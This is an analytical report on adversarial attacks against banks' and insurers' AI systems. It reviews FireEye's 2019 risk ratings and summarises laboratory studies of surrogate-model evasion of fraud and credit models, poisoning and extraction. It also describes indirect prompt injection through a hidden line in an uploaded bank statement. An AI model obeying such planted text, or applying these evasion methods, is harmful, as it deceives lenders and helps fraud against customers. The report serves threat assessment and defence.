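# Attacks on the AI systems of financial institutions: what threat actors can do and what they are likely to target

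## Financial AI systems, the ways to attack them, and the language of threat assessment

Adversarial machine learning is the study and practice of deliberately making machine-learning models fail. Banks, lenders, insurers and trading firms use these models to decide whether a payment looks stolen, whether a borrower will repay or whether a face matches a passport, and increasingly to read documents and answer customers. The models learn statistical patterns from past records instead of following rules written by a programmer. An attacker who chooses the right inputs, or tampers with those records, can make a model give a wrong answer even when the software is working as intended. In 2019 the American security firm FireEye rated most attacks of this kind on financial institutions a low risk, but expected that to change. Judging whether it has changed requires some terms from computer science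 and intelligence analysis.

The number of possible targets has grown. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024), a survey the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms were already using AI, up from 58% in 2022. The two regulators repeated the survey for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026). *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports the new adoption figure as 86% and adds that firms still make limited use of AI to trade autonomously.

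Many of these models come from outside suppliers. Third parties accounted for a third of all AI uses in the 2024 survey. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that two years later they had a part in just over half of the systems that matter most to the firms. The two figures count different things, so they do not show a trend, but both mean that an attacker may be able to learn about a bank's model from a third party.

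### Six kinds of system

A payment-fraud model scores each card payment or transfer just before the money moves, and the bank blocks or reviews payments that score too high. The payer supplies much of the input (the amount, time, payee and device), and the bank adds data from its own records, such as the account's usual spending. A thief with stolen card details gains the value of one payment from a wrong score, which is usually a modest sum. But the thief learns within seconds whether the payment went through and can try again with the next card.

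Credit scoring is slower, and each decision involves more money. Applicants state their own income, job and purpose for the loan, but their repayment history comes from credit bureaus and the lender's own accounts, so they cannot easily change it. An applicant who never intends to repay gains the whole loan if the lender wrongly approves it. The Bank of England lists credit risk assessment and trading among the uses that matter more for financial stability and that AI adoption is now moving into.

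Surveillance models look for money laundering and staff misconduct. They analyse records that the monitored people generate themselves, such as transfers between accounts, trade orders, emails, chat messages and logs of who opened which file. A missed alert brings in no money directly, but the concealment may be worth far more to a laundering network or a dishonest trader than a single stolen payment. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, point out that a corrupted model can also overwhelm compliance teams with false alarms. Unlike a card thief, a launderer doesn't quickly learn whether an attack has worked, because the bank's silence may mean either that it succeeded or that an investigator has opened a file.

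Identity verification determines who may open an account. A remote customer photographs a passport or driving licence and records a selfie or short video. Software compares the two and checks that a live person is in front of the camera. All of the software's input comes from the applicant's own device. An attacker who is wrongly matched gets an account in another person's name and can use it to borrow, receive stolen money or take over the victim's existing accounts.

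Trading and news-analysis systems take data from the widest range of sources. Every market participant contributes to the price and order data, and anyone who can publish a headline, a filing or a social-media post may contribute to the text that a model analyses for signals. A wrong output moves a price or triggers a trade. The attacker profits only by holding a position that gains from the move, so the attack requires capital and good timing as well as a way to manipulate the model's output.

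Assistants built on large language models (systems that generate text) process whatever customers type and, in many designs, also emails, uploaded documents and web pages. How much an attacker gains from a wrong output depends almost entirely on the permissions that the institution has granted the assistant. An attacker gains little from a chatbot that only gives opening hours. But an agent, which is a language model connected to software tools that let it act, may be able to read customer records or start a payment, and an attacker who manipulates it can use those same permissions.

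### Four ways to make a model fail

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), maintains a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. It sorts them first by the attacker's goal: to put a system out of service, to make it give wrong answers, to extract private information or, with generative models, to bypass the owner's restrictions on use. Within each goal, it groups attacks by what the attacker must control to carry them out, such as the training data or the inputs. Four of its classes cover nearly all the attacks discussed below.

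Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it. Researchers first described it for spam filters in 2004, and it became famous about a decade later through images: a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mistake one object for another. A payment has no pixels, and usually nobody looks at it, so the constraint is a different one. Write *x* for the payment record, *f(x)* for the model's fraud score and *t* for the threshold above which the bank blocks. The attacker wants a change *d* such that

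*f(x + d) < t*, at the lowest possible cost to the attacker,

where *d* touches only mutable features, the fields an attacker can change, and *x + d* is still a valid financial record. An attack that meets both conditions is a feasible attack.

Suppose that a bank blocks payments with a fraud score above 0.8, and that a thief's £900 purchase at three in the morning scores 0.9. A £280 purchase at noon might score 0.5. The thief can change the amount and the hour, but not the account's average spending over the past year, which the bank computes. Making smaller purchases also means the thief needs several of them to empty the card. NIST reports that researchers who applied image methods to data with similarly strict constraints, such as network traffic, produced infeasible examples. A success rate from an image experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well an attack would work on payments.

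Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the training data so that the finished model makes wrong judgments. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, an attacker relabels selected past borrowers who defaulted as good customers, and the credit model learns to approve risky loans. This requires access to the lender's database. An outsider without that access might still gradually poison a model that a bank keeps retraining on recent transactions, because the outsider's own transactions become training data. In an experiment included in the survey, Zhan and colleagues fed a few malicious records into each round of retraining. The model's error rate was 0.73% after ten rounds and 30% after fifteen. The experiment used artificial data with two variables, so the numbers do not carry over to a bank, but the late jump suggests why a monitoring team could miss the early rounds.

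NIST considers poisoning hard to carry out in practice because it requires some control over training. The real-world cases it lists are a Microsoft chatbot, Google's spam filter and a malware-scanning service, all of which kept learning from what strangers sent them. Federated learning, in which banks train a joint model without pooling their customer data, gives attackers another way to poison a model. Each bank sends only model updates to a coordinating server, which cannot inspect the records behind them, so one dishonest or compromised participant can corrupt the shared model.

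Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour by querying it many times and training another model on the answers. An attacker might submit hundreds of invented applicants to a lender's online eligibility checker, varying income and debts slightly each time, and train a model on the resulting offers. The attacker could not make an exact copy, but a rough one that matches the lender's model near the line between approval and refusal would be enough for most purposes. Extraction is often a step toward another attack, and in finance the obvious next step is evasion.

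Prompt injection is an attack specific to language models, in which the model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The weakness is in the models' design, because they receive the operator's instructions and the material to be processed as one run of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In a direct injection, the person typing to the assistant tries to override the operator's rules. In an indirect injection, the attacker places the text in something the model will read later. For instance, a loan applicant could hide a line in an uploaded bank statement telling the lender's assistant to describe the applicant as low-risk. An innocent loan officer who asked for a summary would then be deceived.

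### What the attacker knows

The same attack can be easy or close to impossible depending on what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the full model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate which change to the input lowers the score fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. A black-box attacker who sees the numerical score can tell whether the last attempt came closer, which is a large advantage over seeing only "approved" or "declined". Bank customers nearly always see only the decision.

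Black-box evasion is still possible. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than a thousand queries. Sending that many to an image classifier on a cloud service costs almost nothing. But each query against a bank is a real payment or application tied to an account or card, and a run of declined attempts is one of the signs fraud teams look for.

Attackers can avoid most of those queries by developing the attack on a surrogate, a model they train to imitate the target. They collect data similar to the bank's, train the surrogate, and design a white-box attack on it, using their full knowledge of its parameters. They then send the result to the real system. An attack transfers when it is built on one model and succeeds against another. This happens because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to have similar decision boundaries.

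How well this works against a bank depends a good deal on whether the attacker knows the target's feature representation, the exact list of quantities the model takes as input. Many experiments assume the attacker does. NIST singles out finance as a field where that assumption matters, because institutions process their raw data heavily before feeding it to a model. Outsiders can guess that a fraud model uses the payment amount, but few know how a particular bank condenses six months of spending into forty numbers. An employee or the supplier of a third-party model would know. If several banks buy the same product, an attacker may also be able to practice against the one with the weakest monitoring and reuse the result at the others.

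Criminals may evade AI models without using advanced techniques. In a study that NIST summarises, Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used the optimisation methods common in the research literature. Such simple edits still count as evasion, so evidence that criminals lack advanced techniques does not show that they aren't attacking the models.

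### AI as target and AI as weapon

Much public discussion of "AI threats to banks" merges attacks on an institution's AI, in which a model gives the wrong answer, with the use of AI to attack the institution's ordinary computers, staff or customers. A criminal who clones a director's voice and persuades a clerk to make a transfer has used AI, but no model at the bank has failed. The attacker may or may not use AI, the institution's AI may or may not be what fails, and all four combinations occur.

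| | The institution's model gives a wrong answer | A person or an ordinary computer system fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker uses AI** | A deepfake video passes a face check | A cloned voice persuades a clerk to pay |
| **Attacker uses no AI** | A thief keeps payments small enough to score as normal | A stolen password opens the bank's network |

Official and industry documents often cover both columns of the table. FS-ISAC, the body through which financial firms share threat information, puts "GenAI generated attacks", such as phishing and malware written with AI, in the same taxonomy as prompt injection, poisoning and model theft in its *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024). A single list may well suit a security team that has to plan defences against all of them, but anyone assessing how exposed a bank's models are has to separate the two kinds of attack. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from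 now to 2027*, by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), deals mostly with AI as a tool for breaking into computers. It has a separate judgement on AI systems as an added attack surface, meaning new points at which an outsider or insider can influence an institution's systems. A rise in AI-written phishing is evidence about the right-hand column, but almost none about the risk to a bank's credit model.

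Some attacks cross the border. An intruder who breaks into a server by ordinary means and copies a model file has used no adversarial machine learning, and NIST leaves attacks on the platform under a model to traditional cybersecurity. But the intruder now has white-box access to the model, and any evasion attack that follows belongs in the left-hand column.

### Capability, intent and opportunity

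An attack can be possible without anyone being likely to carry it out, and intelligence analysts have a standard way to assess that likelihood. The *Cyber Primer*, a 2022 handbook from the UK Ministry of Defence, describes the level of threat as the sum of intent, capability and opportunity. Intent is an adversary's reason to act, whether declared or shown by past conduct. Capability is what the adversary can do and keep doing. Opportunity is an opening that the adversary finds or creates. "Sum" is imprecise, because the handbook also says that a capability may exist without the intent or opportunity to use it. The factors are more like terms multiplied together, because if any one of them is zero, so is the threat.

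A threat actor is a person or group that carries out or plans hostile cyber activity. When the Bank of England (2023) reviewed its CBEST programme, in which testers simulate realistic attacks on financial firms, the scenarios mainly featured state actors, organised criminal groups and insiders. These groups differ in intent, opportunity and skill. A card-fraud gang always has the intent, and it always has the opportunity because it only needs to send payments, but it may lack skill in machine learning. An employee who prepares training data has the opportunity and perhaps the skill, but rarely the intent. A state agency can hire people with the skill, but it has little reason to commit loan fraud and is more likely to be interested in espionage or disruption.

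The British government scores malicious risks in a similar way. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 National Risk Register, officials weigh intent, capability and the vulnerability of likely targets to estimate the percentage chance that a reasonable worst-case scenario will occur within two years. They score impact separately. "Risk" here combines how likely an event is with how much harm it would do, so a "low risk" can be a frequent event that does little harm or a catastrophe that is very unlikely. The labels also depend on the scale. The register gives its top likelihood score to anything above 25%, because all the events in it are fairly unlikely.

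### Probability and confidence

Words such as "likely" mean different things to different readers. British analysts therefore use a probability yardstick, a fixed table that ties each term to a range. These are the ranges in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025):

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
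| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The gaps between the bands are deliberate or at least harmless, since analysts use words instead of figures to avoid implying more precision than their evidence supports. Some of the terms differ from ordinary usage. A "realistic possibility" is still less likely than not, and "unlikely" covers chances of up to about one in three. The NCSC was therefore allowing a substantial chance of fully automated advanced cyberattacks before 2027 when it called them "unlikely".

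The yardstick does not include "low risk". The common standards of PHIA, the office that sets methods for British intelligence analysts, require anyone who uses other probability language to explain what it means. Private firms do not have to do this, so a reader has to find out what probability, harm and period a firm means by "low".

Analytic confidence is a separate rating of how solid analysts think the basis of a judgement is. On the UK government scale, it can be high, moderate or low. Analysts set the level based on the information they have, how rigorously they have tested it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. A judgement can pair any probability with any level of confidence.

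An invented example shows the difference. Two analysts estimate the chance that a bank of a certain type will suffer a serious attack on its fraud model in a given year. The first has good records covering 200 years of operation across many such banks, with 30 attacks. The second has records covering only 20 years, with 3 attacks. Both estimate 15%, which is "highly unlikely" on the yardstick, and if they also expect modest losses, both will report a low risk. The first can attach high confidence to that judgement and the second, at best, moderate confidence. Both then add records for ten more years of operation, with 5 attacks. The first analyst's estimate becomes 35 in 210, or about 17%, which is still "highly unlikely". The second's becomes 8 in 30, or about 27%, which is "unlikely". A bank can therefore plan around a judgement of "low risk, high confidence" for a while, whereas a handful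 of new cases could overturn one of "low risk, moderate confidence".

In practice, confidence ratings depend on more than the number of records. If attackers acquire a new tool, the first analyst's 200 years of records become a poorer guide to the present, and confidence should fall even though the number of records hasn't changed. Successful evasion of financial models is also hard to detect, because the payment is approved like any other and shows up weeks later, if at all, as an ordinary fraud loss. A short list of known attacks may mean that few people are trying, or that banks do not recognise the attempts that work. An analyst who cannot tell which may have grounds to rate the risk as low, but has little basis for high confidence in that rating.

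## The 2019 FireEye assessment and its five ratings

FireEye published *Breaking the Bank: Weakness in Financial AI Applications* in 2019. Cybertzar reproduces the full text and HSToday the opening paragraphs, but neither gives a date. FireEye judged that threat actors had "limited access to the technology required to conduct disruptive operations" against financial AI systems, and that the risk remained low. The one exception was a high risk that someone would use AI in a disinformation campaign to cause financial panic. For each of five uses of AI in finance, FireEye described a hypothetical attack, rated the risk and stated its confidence.

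FireEye sold security products and, through its Mandiant division, investigated break-ins for clients. The findings in *M-Trends 2019* (2019), its yearly report on attackers' methods, came from those investigations. A firm doing this work learns a lot about stolen passwords, malware and fraudulent transfers, but much less about the manipulation of models, which the banks themselves may not notice.

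In 2021 FireEye sold its products business and the FireEye name, and the remaining company called itself Mandiant. Google announced on 8 March 2022 that it was buying Mandiant for about $5.4 billion (The Hacker News, *FireEye*). Mandiant was a Google subsidiary by the time *By the Numbers* (Stone, 2023) reported on its survey of security executives. Google Threat Intelligence Group now does the intelligence work, and Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) lists it separately from Mandiant Consulting. The group's reporting includes updates on attackers' misuse of AI, such as Joyce (2025) in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*. Google's later judgements therefore come from FireEye's successor, but the analysts may be different and may not mean the same thing by "low".

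### The five ratings

| Use of AI | Attack FireEye imagined | Risk | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing news and online discussion | False information triggers automated trading and a panic | High | High |
| Recommending trades and running portfolios | A flood of trades misleads the system into bad trades | Moderate | Moderate |
| Detecting insider trading, fraud and theft by staff | An insider makes illegal activity look normal | Low | High |
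| Simulating trades | Corrupt training data give a false picture of a trade's effects | Low | Moderate |
| Assessing risk before mergers and other deals | A state distorts a model's estimate of a company's value or risk | Low | High |

Financial firms use language-processing software to find public discussion of a company and judge its tone, which informs trades or estimates of the company's risk. In FireEye's scenario, an attacker publishes false bad news about the company, perhaps supported by deepfakes (AI-made video or audio). FireEye cited the 2013 takeover of the Associated Press's Twitter account as a precedent, when hackers posted a false report of an attack on the White House and share prices fell. The hackers needed control of a trusted account but no adversarial machine learning, and a program that treated the message as bad news for shares was interpreting it correctly. Tim Sloane,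 a payments analyst at Mercator Advisory Group, raises a similar doubt in PaymentsJournal's *AI Experts Claim Bank AI Vulnerable to Cyber Attack*. He expects that a false takeover rumour good enough to fool a trading system would fool human traders too.

FireEye also described this risk in two ways. Its opening summary describes attackers using AI to spread disinformation, while its detailed rating describes false information setting off trading by AI systems. A deepfake that frightens human investors would fit the summary, and a typed hoax that sets off an algorithm would fit the detailed rating. The 2013 hoax used no AI-made content, so it supports only the detailed rating. Under either description, FireEye's one "high" rating is little evidence of whether attackers can manipulate a model by technical means.

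The moderate rating covers systems that pick stocks for investment funds, trade automatically for hedge funds or suggest trades to a client based on the client's past ones. FireEye imagined an attacker flooding the market with trades until the system made trades that harmed its owner. It was particularly concerned that many automated trading tools ran without human supervision, so nobody would be there to notice. This attack requires capital but no access to the fund's computers. FireEye described the fund's loss but did not explain how the attacker would gain from it, which would matter to a criminal but might not matter to a saboteur.

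FireEye's staff surveillance rating covered tools that examine trades, internal communications and other employee data for signs of insider trading, fraud, theft or embezzlement. An insider could exploit weaknesses in the classifier so that erratic trades, data transfers or messages to outsiders passed as normal. Posts on underground forums and social media showed a market for people with inside access to financial institutions, which gave FireEye evidence of a motive. It still rated the risk low, with high confidence, because threat actors lacked the technology to evade "fraud detection systems", by which it meant systems that watch employees. FireEye did not rate attacks on the models that score customers' card payments, so an experiment on card fraud is relevant to its general claim about technology but doesn't directly test this rating.

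FireEye's high confidence is hard to justify from what it wrote. A company that monitors underground forums can judge fairly well whether criminals are selling evasion tools, but it cannot see a trader who has worked out by trial and error, without any tool, which messages the compliance software flags.

Trade simulators use historical data to estimate how a planned trade would affect the market. Fund managers and high-speed traders use them to make decisions such as what time of day to trade, and insurance underwriters use them to study the effects of market-moving events. In FireEye's scenario, an attacker finds out when a company is training its simulator and inserts corrupt data, so the company trades on false estimates of the effects. FireEye rated this a low risk because it requires both sophisticated technology and inside knowledge of the training schedule. But FireEye also said that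 the models retrain regularly on the latest financial information, which gives attackers repeated opportunities to poison them. If a simulator retrains every night, an attacker who can influence the incoming data hardly needs to know the schedule. The attacker would still have to get enough false data into the feed to affect the simulator, and FireEye did not estimate how much that would be.

The last use is risk assessment before what FireEye called market-moving catalysts, such as joint ventures, mergers and research breakthroughs. Insurers use AI to find a client's weak points before such an event. Financial firms can also stress-test their risk models with generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces artificial data and another tries to distinguish it from real data. FireEye imagined state-sponsored spies poisoning the data so that a model overestimated or underestimated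 a company, which might help turn a joint venture into a hostile takeover or knock a rival out of a bidding contest. States had already used ordinary espionage to get their companies better terms when working with foreign ones, and *M-Trends 2019* treated phishing during mergers and acquisitions as a current risk. That record establishes intent and some opportunity, but it doesn't show that a spy inside a bidder's network would alter its risk model when reading its negotiating position might be enough.

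FireEye did not explain why it had high confidence in the low risk rating for deals but only moderate confidence in the one for trade simulation, although both attacks involve poisoning a company's internal model. It may have felt surer about espionage, which it investigated, than about how quantitative funds work. The risk ratings follow a clearer pattern. The two above "low" concern systems that take in public news or market prices, which outsiders can influence without breaking in, whereas poisoning a deal model usually requires breaking into the company first. Staff surveillance is an exception to this pattern, because employees produce much of the data that the system examines. FireEye's low rating for it depends almost entirely on the company's claim about technology.

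### Why FireEye thought the risk was low

FireEye never specified which technology attackers lacked. It can't have meant the basic methods, since it was relying on researchers' demonstrations of them. Its prediction that the methods would become "more commonplace on underground forums" suggests that it meant ready-made tools that criminals could obtain. But it also wrote that some attacks require a copy of the target's model, which the attacker would have to reverse-engineer or take by compromising the systems used to build it. A tool bought on a forum would not supply that copy. The need for a copy was a weaker barrier than it seemed, because an attacker can train a surrogate model instead, as *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues) explains.

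The risk may also have been low because criminals had easier ways to steal. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2019), intruders disrupted business at Cosmos Bank in India, Bank Islami in Pakistan and Redbanc in Chile in late 2018. In February 2019 attackers compromised the payment systems of a Maltese bank and tried to transfer €13 million. None of these attacks required fooling a machine-learning model. Sloane applies the same reasoning to attacks on AI itself. He thinks criminals who wanted to cripple card-fraud detection would be far more likely to break into a supplier and send its customers a sabotaged model, because they already know how to carry out that kind of intrusion.

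If attackers left financial models alone because they lacked the tools, cheaper and better tools should bring more attacks. But if they had simpler options, better tools would make little difference until banks closed those options off or attacking the model became easier. The Carnegie Endowment's account suggests that this could happen at different times in different places. Carnegie describes the intrusions as mostly a problem for central and commercial banks in developing countries, where security was less mature, and judges that an attack on a big Western bank was likely to be exposed. A thief facing a well-defended network has more reason to try a payment or an application that the bank's own model will approve.

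FireEye's advice dealt mainly with poisoning and unsupervised trading. The company recommended regular audits of training data and human supervision so that a wrong output would not automatically cause financial disruption. Sloane is more optimistic about the technical defences. He argues that a bank can feed a model fake data before deployment to see how it behaves, or train a model to recognise fake data and shut the system down. Testing before deployment is sensible but offers little protection to a model that keeps learning afterwards, the kind FireEye was worried about.

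FireEye also treated the difficulty of explaining an AI system's output as an obstacle to adoption. It noted that opaque recommendations make it hard to assign liability for a bad trade and may lead analysts to stop using the system. It also read the GDPR, Europe's data-protection law, as requiring companies to explain decisions made by their models. Opacity is also a security problem, because an analyst who can't tell why a model recommended a trade will struggle to notice that someone has tampered with the model.

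### A forecast that evidence can test

FireEye predicted that as AI tools spread through finance, methods for exploiting them would become more available and operations against the industry would become "increasingly likely". It gave no dates or percentages. AI has already spread through finance in Britain, where Bank of England surveys show that most financial firms use it. Evidence that exploitation methods have become more available would include attack tools or services on criminal markets, and people without specialist training carrying out attacks that once required a researcher.

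In context, FireEye used "operations targeting the financial industry" to mean operations that exploit financial AI, though the phrase could literally include every phishing email sent to a bank. Evidence for the forecast would therefore be an increase in attempts to make an institution's model give a wrong answer, preferably measured against the number of institutions using such models, because a rising count could simply reflect more targets.

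Some of FireEye's predictions for particular systems were firmer than others. It wrote that insiders' use of AI to evade detection "will likely increase" and that applications used to prepare for deals "will likely become an attack surface" for espionage. Later cases could support both predictions, although an application can be an attack surface without having been attacked. FireEye wrote only that future criminals "could" monitor or manipulate trade simulators, which no evidence could realistically disprove.

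The threat could also increase without changing the rating. If the annual chance of a serious attack on a given bank's model went from 1% to 3%, FireEye's forecast would be correct, but the chance would still be "remote" on the British probability yardstick. FireEye did not define "low", "moderate" or "high", or give the probability and loss behind each, so later evidence can show whether the threat grew but not exactly when "low" stopped being right. The forecast would look wrong if years of wider adoption had produced neither usable attack tools nor more attempts, although banks might have missed some attempts.

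### What FireEye left out

FireEye's five uses come mostly from investment banking, fund management and corporate insurance, and retail banking hardly appears. FireEye did not rate attacks on remote identity checks, consumer credit scoring or card-payment fraud models, although these are the systems that an ordinary criminal can reach with a phone and a stolen identity. It mentioned deepfakes only as a way to spread false news, and did not consider that one might pass a face check. Its omission of assistants built on large language models is more understandable, since banks had barely begun to use them in 2019. The taxonomy that Zeng and colleagues published seven years later divides attacks on financial AI into seventeen subtypes, including prompt injection and the use of deepfakes to defeat identity checks, neither of which appears in FireEye's five scenarios.

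Sloane's commentary does discuss consumer lending and card payments. He considers an attacker who floods a lender with fake loan applications so that its model learns false patterns, and answers that a competent team would never train on data it hadn't carefully checked. That defense works only if the checkers can tell fake applications from real ones, which may be difficult when the details are plausible. He also doubts that anyone could alter card data on a large scale, because the input is highly secure and follows a strict international format. But a card thief doesn't need to alter data on its way to the bank, because the thief can choose the amount and time of a transaction before a secure channel transmits them.

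FireEye cited no observed attack on a financial model. The real events and activity it mentioned were the Associated Press hoax, the trade in insider access, past espionage around business deals, and stock-manipulation scams it had examined earlier. These are good reasons to think people would want to attack such models, but they don't show how well the attacks would work. FireEye relied on academic research for that. Its example of evasion was a model that mistook the digit 6 for a 2, and image results of this kind carry over poorly to payments.

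## Laboratory attacks on fraud and credit models

FireEye illustrated evasion with a misread digit. Researchers have since attacked models that score payments and loan applications, with success rates ranging from almost zero to 100%. Much of that variation comes from differences in which fields each team lets the attacker change.

### A fraud score with one field out of reach

Suppose that a bank computes its fraud score from three features: the amount *A* in hundreds of pounds, the number of hours *H* between the payment and the customer's usual shopping time, and the number *D* of payments the bank has declined on the card in the past week. The formula is

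*s* = 0.05 × *A* + 0.02 × *H* + 0.05 × *D*

and the bank blocks any payment that scores 0.5 or more. A thief plans to spend £900 ten hours away from the usual time, on a card with three declines. That payment would score 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.80, and the bank would block it. The thief can change the amount and the hour but cannot erase the declines. Waiting for the usual hour takes off 0.20, and any amount under £700 then brings the score below 0.5. The thief gives up about £200 and gets away with the rest.

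A second bank uses the same features with different weights:

*s* = 0.02 × *A* + 0.005 × *H* + 0.19 × *D*

The £900 payment again scores 0.80 (0.18 + 0.05 + 0.57). But the declines alone now contribute 0.57, so the bank would block even a one-penny payment at the ideal hour. The thief can easily evade the first model but not this one, even though both give the original payment the same score.

Any linear score splits in this way into a fixed part *F*, from features the attacker cannot change, and a mutable part *M*. Evasion is possible only if

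*F* + *M*(min) < *t*

where *t* is the threshold and *M*(min) is the lowest value the attacker can give the mutable part while the payment is still worth making. *F* is 0.15 at the first bank and 0.57 at the second.

The thief doesn't know the weights, so he or she has to find out by trial which payments get through. At the first bank, each failed attempt adds 0.05 to every later score on that card, which lowers the largest payment that can get through by £100.

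Real fraud models are rarely this simple. Many of their inputs are also only partly under the thief's control, such as the difference between the payment the thief makes and the customer's average payment. The first experiments on bank data had to deal with such inputs.

### Bank transfers, loan applications and purchase histories

A bank's software combines each payment with the customer's history before passing it to the model. It might compute the number of payments in the past day, the total over the past month and how far the payment is from the customer's average. An attack designed for images would change these computed numbers directly, and could easily produce a record that no real payment could create, such as three payments today that average €400 and total €500.

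Carminati and colleagues, at the Politecnico di Milano, tried three such attacks on a neural network they had trained. The two most effective attacks fooled it more than 98% of the time. Only 16% of the altered records also fooled a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, even though it was trained on the same data.

An attack published in 2020 starts from raw payments. The attacker trains a surrogate fraud model on old bank data, picks an amount to steal and generates possible payment times around the victim's past activity. The attacker then recomputes the derived features for each candidate payment, runs the surrogate on them, and sends only the payments that the surrogate classifies as legitimate. The attacker fully controls only the amount and the time, because the money has to go to an accomplice's account that the victim has never paid before.

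The team had two sets of real transfers from one banking group, with 548,833 payments from 2012–13 and 470,801 from 2014–15. Neither contained known fraud, so the researchers worked with the bank's experts to add invented frauds that followed real schemes. In the version of the attack that assumed the least knowledge, the attacker trained the surrogate on the older set and attacked detectors trained on the newer one. The detectors flagged the most suspicious 1% of payments, about as many as the bank's staff could inspect. The attacker planned to make 20 payments of €2,500, 10 of €10,000 or 5 of €15,000 from each victim's account. The ranges below cover all three plans.

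| Detector | Ordinary invented frauds missed | Attack payments missed | Victims for whom the detector caught the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| XGBoost | 6% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Active learning | 10% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| BankSealer | 89% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

XGBoost is a widely used program that builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The active-learning detector combines an anomaly detector with a random forest trained on analysts' feedback, and BankSealer is the system the bank was using. BankSealer and the logistic regression, a weighted score much like the one in the example above, missed more than half of ordinary frauds, so the attack had little room to raise their miss rates. The random forest shows the attack's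 effect more clearly, because it missed 4% of ordinary frauds and about 60% of the attacker's.

Even so, the random forest caught most of the attackers, because each victim's losses came from several payments and it flagged at least one of them in more than two-thirds of cases. The researchers thought this made the method very unattractive to a real criminal.

An attacker with full knowledge of the detector could copy it exactly. By sending only payments that the copy clearly passed, this attacker escaped detection every time, but had to abandon many planned payments. Under the plan of five €15,000 payments, the fully informed attacker took €7.7 million from customers protected by the random forest, while the uninformed one took €8.1 million. Under the other two plans, full knowledge roughly doubled the amount stolen.

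Partial knowledge of the bank's system helped attackers surprisingly little. Attackers who had the bank's training data, or who knew exactly how it computed its features, did about as well as those who had neither. NIST considers knowledge of the features an important advantage, but it may matter less to an attacker who searches over raw payments and needs only a rough idea of which ones will pass.

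The attacker still needs a bank's transaction data to train the surrogate, about a month of the victim's payment history, and the ability to send payments from the victim's account. Malware on the victim's device could supply the last two, but Carminati and colleagues considered the training data much harder to get. Both of their datasets came from the same banking group, so the experiment does not show whether a surrogate trained on one bank's customers would work against another bank.

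Credit applications are more open to manipulation because applicants fill in many of the fields themselves. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony, 2021) describes attacks on an XGBoost model trained on a public set of 1,000 German loan applications. The study used three attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library, and at first all three failed completely. The software was set to treat 0.5 as the score above which a model rejects an application, which is the usual convention for images, but this model rejected anything above 0.192. The attacks therefore stopped at scores such as 0.4, which the software counted as successes but the model still rejected.

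Once the researchers had entered the correct threshold, every attack succeeded on every application. The success rate stayed at 100% when they ruled out impossible values and held constant four fields that the applicant could not change, including age and credit history. In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's checking account lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127.

The result in that example also depends heavily on which fields are treated as fixed. A lender that checks account status against bank records would not rely on the applicant's own statement. The attack software could also query the model as often as it needed, which an applicant cannot do.

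The same team then tried a more realistic attack. They built a surrogate of a fraud-detection system in commercial use, altered 44 fraudulent transactions to fool the surrogate, and submitted them to the real system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and automatically accepted 6, or 13.6%. The researchers kept the nature of the system secret, so outsiders can't judge how typical it was, and with only 44 attempts the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 27%. This is the only result here from a live system, and it is far below the 100% they achieved in the laboratory. Even so, that rate may be enough for a criminal who loses little when a transaction is refused.

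These experiments are relevant to FireEye's claim that threat actors had limited access to the technology. By 2021 the attack software was free, and adapting it to a loan model required correcting a threshold and adding some rules about valid values. A bank's data and access to its model remained much harder to obtain.

Some newer models process a customer's purchases in order, much as a language model processes words. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021) tested attacks on such models using real data from three financial institutions. Each model predicted a customer's age group, whether the customer would leave the bank or whether a borrower would default; none was designed to detect fraud. Customers cannot edit their past purchases but can make new ones, so the most realistic attacks only added purchases at the end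 of the history.

Adding six purchases to histories that averaged 268 changed the default model's prediction for 56% of borrowers. The attacker didn't know the target's parameters but had trained a surrogate of the same type on a separate part of the same bank's data. When the surrogate had a different design from the target, the figure fell to 36%. In a test on one of the age datasets, limiting the attacker's spending made no consistent difference, because the model relied more on the type of shop than on the price. The attack would therefore cost little. The results count any changed prediction, including those that make a reliable borrower look likely to default, so they don't show how many bad borrowers could get approved by adding purchases.

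The results of a later contest were less favourable to attackers without inside knowledge. *Designing an attack-defense game* (Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2023) describes how 58 participants attacked a model that predicted default from purchase histories. They could change at most ten purchases per customer. The organisers measured success by ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Random guessing would score 0.5. Participants with full access to the model lowered its score from about 0.69 to 0.25, which means it usually ranked the non-defaulter as riskier. The organisers estimated that an attacker might need only two weeks with a leaked model to do this.

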